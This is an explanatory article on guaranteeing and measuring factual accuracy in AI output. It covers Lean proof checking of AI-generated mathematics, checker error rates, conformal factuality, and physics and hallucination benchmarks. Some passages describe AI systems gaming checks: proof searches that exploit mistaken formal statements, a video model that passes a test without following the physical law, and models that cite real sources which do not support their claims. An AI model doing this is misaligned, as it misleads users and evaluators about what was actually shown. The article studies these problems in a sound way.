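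The scores that Ackermann and Emanuilov report do not support their claim that their method is necessary and sufficient for preventing hallucinations in areas with structured knowledge. The system releases only claims that are in the graph, and the evaluation uses the same graph to decide which questions the system should answer. The evaluation also assumes that the extraction program makes no mistakes. Under these conditions, the system gives no false answers almost by definition. The researchers ran each test only once, and the system rejected only 50% of the claims that broke its rules.

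A language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, mainly alternative names and some measurements, so the system can accept one model's hallucination because another model added it to the graph. Ambiguous names can also lead to errors. The United States has more than one Colorado River, so the system can accept a length that belongs to the wrong river.

The system therefore guarantees that a claim agrees with the database if the extraction program recognizes it and translates it correctly. This holds for any question and any language model, but it does not cover claims the program misses. The published algorithm passes an answer unchecked if the program extracts no claims from it. A fixed template would close this gap, because every claim would be in a known place. The database would then supply the facts, and the language model would only choose which template to fill in.

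## Checking answers before they are released

A template filled in from a database can state only what the database contains. A developer who wants anything new has to let the model write freely and then check the finished answer. Some checkers are exact, so they never pass an output that breaks the condition as written. For example, adding up the mass in every cell of a simulated tank checks its total mass exactly, and a calculator does the same for 17 × 23 = 391. For most claims about the world, the only checkers are fallible ones, such as a person or a second language model, which let some falsehoods through.

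### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof checker. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that such tools treat a mathematical statement as a type (a programmer's term for a kind of data) and a proof as a program.

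Suppose we want to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. The proof is a program that receives whole numbers m and n, with a = 2m and b = 2n, and must return a whole number whose double is a + b. It returns m + n, together with a derivation of 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step of the derivation follows from the axioms or earlier results. If the program returned m · n instead, the derivation would fail and the kernel would reject the proof.

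The kernel uses no information about who wrote the proof. If a generator gets only one proof in a thousand right, the developer may need to run it many times before the kernel accepts one, but that proof is as valid as one by a careful mathematician.

Human referees can't offer this. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, and Hales began looking for a way to have a computer check it. AI systems now produce much longer proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the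 non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A release in August had contained only ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. For the October release, OpenAI offered formal versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

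OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals and formal proofs for about 42% of the main results.

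None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for formal proof. A single sign error caused all three withdrawals, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so one random error would probably have occurred among those anyway. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel checks each step and would have rejected one with the wrong sign.

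Specialists have examined only some of the 722 papers, so three withdrawals do not mean an error rate of 0.4%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) cites two other mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

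OpenAI withheld the proof of a later result. In late October it said that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, on a firm mathematical footing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Withholding a proof stops a wrong one from spreading but also stops other experts from finding errors, and OpenAI had already made the claim public.

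### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, whereas Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers.

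A mistake that makes the formal statement false does little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version of a theorem about natural numbers accidentally includes the condition n < 0. No natural number meets this condition, so the formal version is true and has a very short proof that has nothing to do with the original question. A system that searches for any proof the kernel will accept is likely to find it.

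Some formal statements are easy to check by reading them. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of this claim is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which human experts check.

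Other statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. The theorem is that the list is complete, so a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made it false and impossible to prove. This reasoning does not apply to mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

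Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper.

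Fixing the formal statement before the search begins prevents some of these problems. A tool on Reservoir, the package index for Lean, replays a submitted proof through the kernel and checks that every theorem has the same name and statement as in a target file. It also compares the definitions, so a generator can't make a theorem easier by redefining "prime". Someone still has to write the target correctly. The Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of formal problem statements, includes a request for users to correct "misformalisations".

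A reviewer has to look at a proof's assumptions as well. Lean lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add an axiom without proof, and a finished proof may depend on either. The kernel can also have bugs, and Buzzard mentions a recent soundness bug, which might have let Lean accept a proof of something false. Even a rare bug matters when an AI system makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

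Finally, someone has to run the check, which can be difficult for very large proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer didn't have enough memory to compile the 13 million lines. He could do so only after the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A true theorem and a doubtful paper

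A formal proof can establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI announced the solution in September 2026 and said that its model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalize and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

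Hindustan Times reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, readers can trust the theorem but not necessarily the written argument. This matters to mathematicians who want to use the argument's techniques on other problems.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into formal language. Resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. The result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from confirming that nine particular lines have the intended meaning. Formal proofs about the physical world have a further weakness because they also depend on a model of that world.

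### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose that 20% of a language model's claims are false, and that a fallible checker passes 90% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 800 are true and 720 of those pass. Of the 200 false claims, 4 pass. The share of false claims among those released is

4 / (720 + 4) = 0.55%

The check reduces the error rate from 20% to about 0.6%, at the cost of 80 true claims.

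The same checker does much worse when most of the candidates are wrong. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 unsolved mathematical problems and solves 300. The checker passes 270 of the correct solutions and 74 of the 3,700 wrong ones, so about 22% of the 344 released solutions are wrong. An exact checker would pass none of the wrong ones, which is why formal proof is particularly valuable for open problems.

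The figure of 2% may also be too optimistic. A developer measures it on a collection of false claims, but the checker may be worse at spotting this particular generator's false claims, because language models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. Suppose the checker has learned 50 of the 200 false claims as facts and therefore passes 90% of them, as it does with true claims. It then releases 45 of those 50 and 3 of the other 150, and the error rate rises to 6.3%.

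The table shows this case and two others, each starting with 1,000 questions, of which the model answers 800 correctly and 200 wrongly.

| Procedure | True answers released | False answers released | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, no shared errors | 720 | 4 | 0.6% |
| One checker, 50 shared errors | 720 | 48 | 6.3% |
| Two checkers, both with the same 50 shared errors | 648 | 41 | 5.9% |
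| One checker, no shared errors, up to 100 attempts per question | 800 | 173 | 17.8% |

A second checker hardly helps if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If their errors were independent, the two would both pass only 0.04% of the false answers, and the error rate would be about 0.01%.

The last row describes a program that asks the model again whenever the checker rejects an answer. It assumes that the model always gets the 800 easier questions right and gives a new wrong answer to each of the others at every attempt. Each wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. With unlimited attempts, the error rate would return to 20%, the rate without a checker. More attempts do no harm if the checker is exact, but a developer who uses a fallible checker should limit the number of attempts and measure the error rate of the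 whole procedure.

Language models also reject claims that may be correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the new manuscripts. The model's reply was that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". That reply alone doesn't show whether the model rejected a correct result or found a real error, so an expert still has to read the proof.

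### Real sources that do not support the claim

Giving the checker information from outside both models is one way to avoid shared misconceptions. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages, and the language model uses them to write an answer with a citation for each claim. A person or another program can then compare each claim with its source. Models that search the web still make errors, and benchmarks can measure how often.

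A program can check exactly whether a cited page exists and whether a quoted sentence appears on it, which exposes invented references. It is harder to decide whether the sentence supports the claim. Suppose an answer says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites a newspaper article from that year. The article exists and mentions both the bridge and the year, but it does not support the claim, because it reports that engineers expect to open the bridge the following spring.

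People make such mistakes too. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, had listed them as "open", but he explained that this meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes. A program that compared the announcement with the website would have found the word "open" next to every problem and accepted the claim.

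A model can also overlook supporting evidence in the source it is given. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tests how the position of facts in a long text affects models' ability to extract them and draw inferences from them. ChatGPT-5-mini got ten out of ten right when the facts were mostly near the two ends of the text. When they were clustered in the middle and the prompt told the model not to make anything up, its scores fell to zero. Claude-4.5-haiku still found 30% to 60% of the clustered facts but often failed every question that required an inference. The Gemini and DeepSeek models did well wherever the facts were. The paper suggests that safety filters in ChatGPT-5-mini treated the dense evidence as noise, but the scores alone don't establish the cause. A checker with this weakness would reject well-supported claims because of where the evidence appears in the source.

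### Deleting claims with a proved error rate

Conformal factuality, the method by Mohri and Hashimoto that deletes the least certain claims from an answer, turns a fallible score into a guarantee. It relies on a statistical technique called conformal prediction. For a target of at most 10% of answers with a false claim, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The developer collects 99 calibration questions of the kind that users will ask, and splits the model's answer to each into separate claims. People mark every claim as true or false according to a reference.
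2. A program gives each claim a confidence score, such as the share of several fresh answers that repeat it.
3. For each question, the developer records the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none.
4. The developer sorts the 99 recorded numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold.
5. When a user asks a new question, the program deletes every claim whose score is not above the threshold.

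One of the calibration answers might contain these four claims:

| Claim | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | 0.95 | True |
| It is made of steel | 0.90 | True |
| Its designer also built the town hall | 0.60 | False |
| It replaced a ferry | 0.40 | True |

The recorded number is 0.60 because deleting every claim with that score or lower leaves only true claims. If the final threshold is 0.75, a new answer with the same scores keeps its first two claims and loses both the false claim about the town hall and the true one about the ferry.

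The proof ranks the new answer's highest false score, which is unknown, together with the 99 calibration numbers. If the questions are exchangeable, the new number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. When its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration numbers are below it, so it cannot exceed the threshold, which is the 90th calibration number. The program then deletes every false claim in the new answer. The probability of this is 90%, and ties between the numbers can only raise it.

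For n calibration questions and an error target α, the developer takes the number with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 8 questions and a 10% target, the rank is 9, but there are only 8 numbers, so the program would have to delete everything. With 99 questions and a 1% target, the rank is 99, which is the highest number, so a single false claim with a very high score in one calibration answer would set the threshold for every user.

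The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the scores. It would hold even if they were random, but the threshold would then be so high that hardly any text would remain. The proof sets no limit on how much text the method deletes, so a developer has to measure this separately. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on short biographies, search questions and mathematics problems, and report that it can guarantee correctness at levels of 80% to 90% while keeping more than half of the original output.

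### Different guarantees for different questions

As explained earlier, the 90% is an average over questions, which can hide a group with far more errors, and over possible calibration sets. A developer usually collects only one such set. With 99 examples and no ties, the proportion of answers without false claims varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 · 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.03

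A developer could therefore easily end up with a filter that achieves 87% instead of 90%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, refine the guarantee so that it can hold for groups of questions separately. Let X be the question, α(X) the error rate that the developer allows for it, and I a number that is 1 if the filtered answer is acceptable and 0 if it is not. In its simplest form, their condition is

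average of f(X) · (I − (1 − α(X))) = 0

for every function f in a family that the developer chooses. If f is always 1 and α is always 10%, the condition says that 90% of all answers are acceptable. If f is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, it says the same about medical questions alone. To meet several such conditions at once, the threshold has to vary with the question.

The allowed error rate can also vary by subject. A developer might promise a 95% chance that an answer is acceptable for well-known subjects and a 60% chance for obscure ones, where a 95% promise would require deleting nearly everything. The lower rate gives the user a more useful answer. "Acceptable" can also be defined more loosely than "free of false claims", for example as "at most one false claim".

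More detailed guarantees need more data. If 10% of the 99 calibration questions are about obscure subjects, the developer has only about ten examples of them, barely enough for a separate 10% target. The guarantee is still an average within each group, so among medical questions, those about rare diseases may have many more errors than the rest.

None of this helps if new answers contain a kind of falsehood that the calibration answers did not. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests this for systems that use retrieval by replacing some of the true claims in the test data with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and leaving the calibration data unchanged. As the share of planted claims rose, measured factuality fell sharply to below the target. Setting a very high target could raise factuality again, but only by also removing many correct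 claims.

The planted claims broke the theorem's assumption of exchangeability, so the result does not contradict the theorem. The scores did not reliably separate these false claims from true ones. A developer could restore the guarantee by adding similar false claims to the calibration answers at the same rate, but would have to know that rate in advance and accept a higher threshold, which deletes more text.

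### What a passed check guarantees

If a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whatever the problem and however unreliable the generator, provided that the checker's kernel has no relevant bug and the proof contains no gaps or unwanted assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Conformal factuality guarantees that, for questions exchangeable with the calibration questions, on average at least 90% of answers contain no claim that the human labellers would judge false.

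A fallible checker alone cannot guarantee any level of accuracy. But a developer can bound the error rate of released claims by having experts examine a random sample of them. This method has the same limits as testing a trained model.

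## Measuring how often a finished model breaks the constraint

Testing a model on random cases can bound its violation rate but can never show that the rate is zero. If a model breaks the constraint with probability p in each independent trial, the probability that n trials contain no violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance of seeing no violation is about 5%. A model with a higher rate would show at least one violation more than 95% of the time, so a developer who finds none in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, if n trials produce no violation, the rate is below about 3/n with the same confidence. A rate of 0.1% still means about 10,000 violations in ten million uses. Bounding the rate at one in ten million would take about 30 million trials without a violation.

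The trials have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 questions, each worded in 30 ways, and the model gets all wordings of a question right or all of them wrong. Then there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. Choosing a model after the test also weakens the bound. If a developer tests 20 versions on 3,000 independent trials each, and every version has a true rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one finishes without a violation.

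The bound covers only inputs like those in the test. If all 3,000 trials show falling balls, but 1% of users' requests are for pouring water and the model always breaks the constraint on those, the violation rate in use is at least 1%. Kang and colleagues' ball videos showed how much the violation rate can differ between kinds of input.

### Errors that people can see

Current video models break physical laws so often that a small test is enough to show it. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested Wan 2.2, Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.5, Sora 2 and a fast version of Veo 3.1. They selected 2,486 real clips showing a clear physical process, gave the models the first frame and a caption, and had them generate the rest. Human viewers found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones, which showed kitchen tasks such as cutting and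 pouring. Ninety experts recorded when the errors occurred and which physical principles they violated.

These rates describe scenes chosen for their physics, so a video of somebody talking would probably contain fewer errors. They also depend on clip length. If each second of video had an independent 30% chance of containing an error, 83% of five-second clips and 94% of eight-second clips would contain at least one. Counting flawed videos also gives a cup floating in mid-air the same weight as a slightly wrong splash.

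A rating scale preserves that distinction. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), 459 people rated 2,000 videos by eight models from 1 (fully implausible) to 5 (fully plausible). The open model Wan2.2 and Google's Veo-3.1 tied for first place at 3.28, and the lowest score was 2.56. Veo scored higher on fluids (3.65 against 3.18), and Wan scored slightly higher on solid bodies (3.23 against 3.12). Each person rated only about 13 videos, to limit fatigue. Rankings from separate halves of the ratings agreed closely, so the ranking is stable, but the raters may still share wrong intuitions about physics.

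### Two objects under the same law

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid the problem of a video's unknown scale by putting two objects in each scene and comparing them. For example, if two balls fall from different heights, the ratio of the heights must equal the square of the ratio of the falling times, whatever the scale or frame rate. If a and b are two quantities that the law requires to be equal, the score is

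1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

A score of 1 means the law holds exactly. If one ball falls from twice the height of the other and both land at the same moment, the score is 0.67.

The researchers filmed real experiments, edited some of the pictures to vary the background, and gave the first frames of 529 scenes to six models. The table shows the average over all eight phenomena and the results for four of them.

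| Model | Overall | Free fall | Sliding with friction | Springs | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.419 | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.099 | 0.017 |
| Omni | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.852 | 0.308 | 0.054 |
| Veo-3.1 | 0.379 | 0.524 | 0.387 | 0.381 | 0.000 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.307 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.199 | 0.365 | 0.319 | 0.147 | 0.015 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.148 | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.130 | 0.074 |

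All six models scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, so a video's visual quality is not evidence that its physics is correct. Larger versions did better overall but not on every phenomenon. Google's Omni, from 2026, did not beat Wan2.2-14B, from 2025, but the 0.01 difference is too small to rank them.

The momentum scores lower every model's average and are hard to interpret. In these scenes, balls hit two blocks, and the score is the share of scenes in which the correct block slides farther. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so scores near zero suggest that in many videos the blocks could not be ranked, perhaps because they did not move.

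### Forty physics experiments

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends measurement beyond mechanics to optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension. Eight models each generated four videos for each of the same 40 tasks, 1,280 in total. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, first rated whether the objects stayed visible and coherent. This rating contributes up to 15 of each video's 100 points. The other 85 depend on physical measurements and count only if the rating is at least 80 out of 100.

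| Model | Overall | Free fall | Light reflection | Floating ice melts | Ice with a stone melts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 29.5 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 15.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 54.9 | 25.8 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 35.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | 34.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
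| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 32.0 | 23.6 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Newer models mostly did better on this test. The top four are all from 2026, and Wan2.2, the best model in *Principia*, came fifth. LingBot-Video, also from 2026, came sixth. Even the leaders did badly at free fall, although all the free-fall videos were coherent enough to pass the first check.

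The two ice tasks show how a model can pass a test without following the physical law it tests. When floating ice melts, the water level should stay the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level should drop, because the stone sinks and then displaces less water than it did while the ice held it up. A model that always kept the level constant would pass the first task and fail the second. Seedance's scores fit this pattern, but they don't show why it failed the second task, where all 15 of its points came from coherence.

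Most measurements convert an error e into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e/a), where the researchers choose the tolerance a, so Seedance's score of 57.8 does not mean that it obeys physics 58% of the time. For example, a pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. If it takes only 1.8 times as long, the squared ratio is 3.24 instead of 4, a relative error of 0.19. The chosen tolerance of 0.20 gives a score of 0.51, but a tolerance of 0.05 would give 0.21.

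Gao and colleagues also tested their measuring program on 480 simple animations that obeyed the laws. The animations scored 97.5 on average, so the program rarely penalizes correct motion when the picture is clear. Generated videos are harder to measure because objects in them blur, merge or disappear.

### Changing one condition at a time

A model can score well on both of these tests by reproducing what usually happens. *PhysResponse*, by Li and colleagues, tests whether a model responds to the physical conditions it is given. It changes one condition, such as gravity, friction or starting speed, and keeps the others fixed. A program then reruns the scene in a simulator with many values of that condition and picks the value whose motion best matches the generated video.

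For correct videos, the program recovered gravity with an error of 3.6%. For videos from MiniMax-H3, the best of ten models, the error was 73.5%. The models hardly responded to the gravity requested in the prompt. The rank correlation between the requested and the recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When the prompt asked for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared, the motion in one MiniMax-H3 video matched 11.8, which is more than the Earth's.

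The researchers also looked for conditions where a small change reverses the outcome. In one scene, a book tips a can onto a shelf only if it moves fast enough. A model that always shows the can staying put gets the slow case right and the fast one wrong. It scores 50% when each video is scored separately, but zero when a pair counts only if both outcomes are right.

PhysRVG, whose objects barely move, came very close to this, with about 50% on single videos and 0% on pairs. MiniMax-H3 got up to 69.6% of single videos near the critical point right, but at most 23.1% of pairs. Wan2.2 did best on pairs, with 42.1%, when the prompts described the expected outcome. Without those descriptions, no model exceeded 12.0% on pairs.

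A correct outcome is weak evidence of correct physics. Of 2,385 videos checked for both gravity and outcome, 929 had the right outcome despite a large error in gravity. Only 48 had nearly the right gravity but the wrong outcome.

### Automatic judges

Because human ratings are expensive, many developers use a vision-language model to judge whether a video obeys physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four such models on real recordings and simulations, including some simulations designed to break a physical law. Gemini-3-Flash was right in 66% of cases. The other three were right in 50% to 55%, which is close to guessing, and they included the more expensive Gemini-3.1-Pro, at 55%. Gemini-3-Flash was right 90% of the time about springs but only 47% of the time about rolling cylinders.

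Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74.4% of the flawed third-person videos and 90.1% of the flawed first-person ones. Using it as a judge can therefore reverse a comparison between the two groups. With no false positives, it would flag about 21% of the third-person videos and 9% of the first-person ones, so the first-person videos would look better even though people found errors in more of them.

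Training a judge for the task helps. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on their human ratings and reduced the overall bias to 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. But individual ratings can still be wrong when the overall bias is low, because ratings that are too high and too low can cancel out. For example, a judge that gave every video the average human rating would have no overall bias, but its ratings would not distinguish good videos from bad ones.

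Measuring the motion works somewhat better than asking a model to judge the video. Gao and colleagues compared how people and programs ordered pairs of videos by physical correctness, with ties allowed. Their measuring program agreed with a human rater on 51.6% of the pairs, while a vision-language model agreed with the rater on 43.4%. Two human ratings agreed on only 56.6%, so human judgment is a rough standard for differences this small.

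### Invented sources and unsupported claims

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures hallucination in language models with 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming. It is meant to stay hard when a model can search the web, since GPT-5 with search already scores 95.1% on SimpleQA. Another language model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judge program then retrieves the sources, including full research papers, and compares them with the claims.

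| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search halved Claude's average error rate, but it slightly increased Claude's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's rate in law. The average also combines two measures. In programming, the rate is the share of whole responses that use a nonexistent package or function, while in the other subjects it is the share of individual claims that are wrong. Counting by response can give a much higher rate. If 10% of claims were wrong independently of each other, 41% of responses with five claims would contain an error.

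A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true claim with a wrong citation therefore counts too, and the 60% does not mean that 60% of Claude's claims were false. For the research questions, subtracting the claims with a bad reference from the total leaves those with a real source that does not support them:

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Real source, unsupported claim |
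|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved Claude's share of unsupported claims but hardly changed GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because GPT-5.2 cites more research papers, while Claude cites more encyclopaedic pages. The models cannot open PDF files from their search results, so GPT-5.2 may often cite a paper without having read it. Claude's advantage may therefore depend more on which sources it chooses than on how carefully it uses them.

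Larger and newer models did better, with rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Because errors repeat in this way, the rates are less precise than the number of claims suggests. The rate for each subject other than programming comes from up to 1,500 claims in 100 conversations. For a rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if the claims were independent, but about 9 points if the claims in each conversation were all right or all wrong together.

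The judge program has an advantage over the video judges because it can compare each claim with a text. It agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of its verdicts about whether a source existed and 87.9% of those about whether the source supported the claim. A measured rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 18% if all the disagreements about support were false alarms, or about 42% if they were all missed errors. The check covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions.

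### Three rates for the same model

The numbers are very different on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In April 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The hallucination rate on this test is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or abstained on. GPT-5.5's rate is 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 57 right and 37 wrong, and abstained on 6. Its error rate is therefore 37% of all questions, or 39% of the questions it answered.

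GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 94% of the questions. No other model was more accurate, so Gemini answered at most about 79% and Claude at most about 72%. Claude also gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5, whatever its accuracy, because it answered wrongly on 36% of the questions it did not get right, which is at most 36% of all questions.

A model can become more useful while its rate on this test gets worse. If it gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40, its rate is 20 out of the 60 it didn't get right, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had skipped, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, even though it makes no new errors. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index. According to CodingFleet, it penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions, and is zero when a model gets as many right as wrong. The index matches the scoring rule with L = 1 described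 earlier, and GPT-5.5's figures would give it a score of about 20.

Other tests differ in what they measure as well as in how they count errors. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares a model's statements with an artificial reference world, so the model does not have to recall rare facts. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 17.1% on its hardest tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) describes a leaderboard that measures whether a model stays faithful to a text it has been given. A model could do well on that test and still invent facts when it has no text. Comparing two models therefore requires running both on the same test, with the same settings and scoring rule.

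### What a clean test guarantees

If a developer tests a model on n independent cases drawn from the same distribution as its future uses, and an exact checker finds no violations, the violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the tested version and settings, since even switching on web search raised some error rates in *HalluHard* and lowered others.

A checker that misses violations weakens the bound. If it detects a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(s · n). If a judge detects a quarter of the flawed videos, for example, 3,000 trials without a reported violation bound the rate at about 0.4% instead of 0.1%. The developer also has to know s, which can change when a new model makes new kinds of errors. For the total mass in a simulated tank, s is 1, but for claims about the world the developer has to estimate it from cases that people have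 checked, and their verdicts can be wrong too.

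## Whether any method could guarantee truth in general

A test can show that a model rarely states falsehoods, but only a proof could show that it never does. Such proofs exist for narrow domains, such as a program that prints only entries from a correct database. Several researchers argue that no method could extend these proofs to every question, though one well-known theorem partly supports the opposite view.

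### A truth chosen to contradict the model

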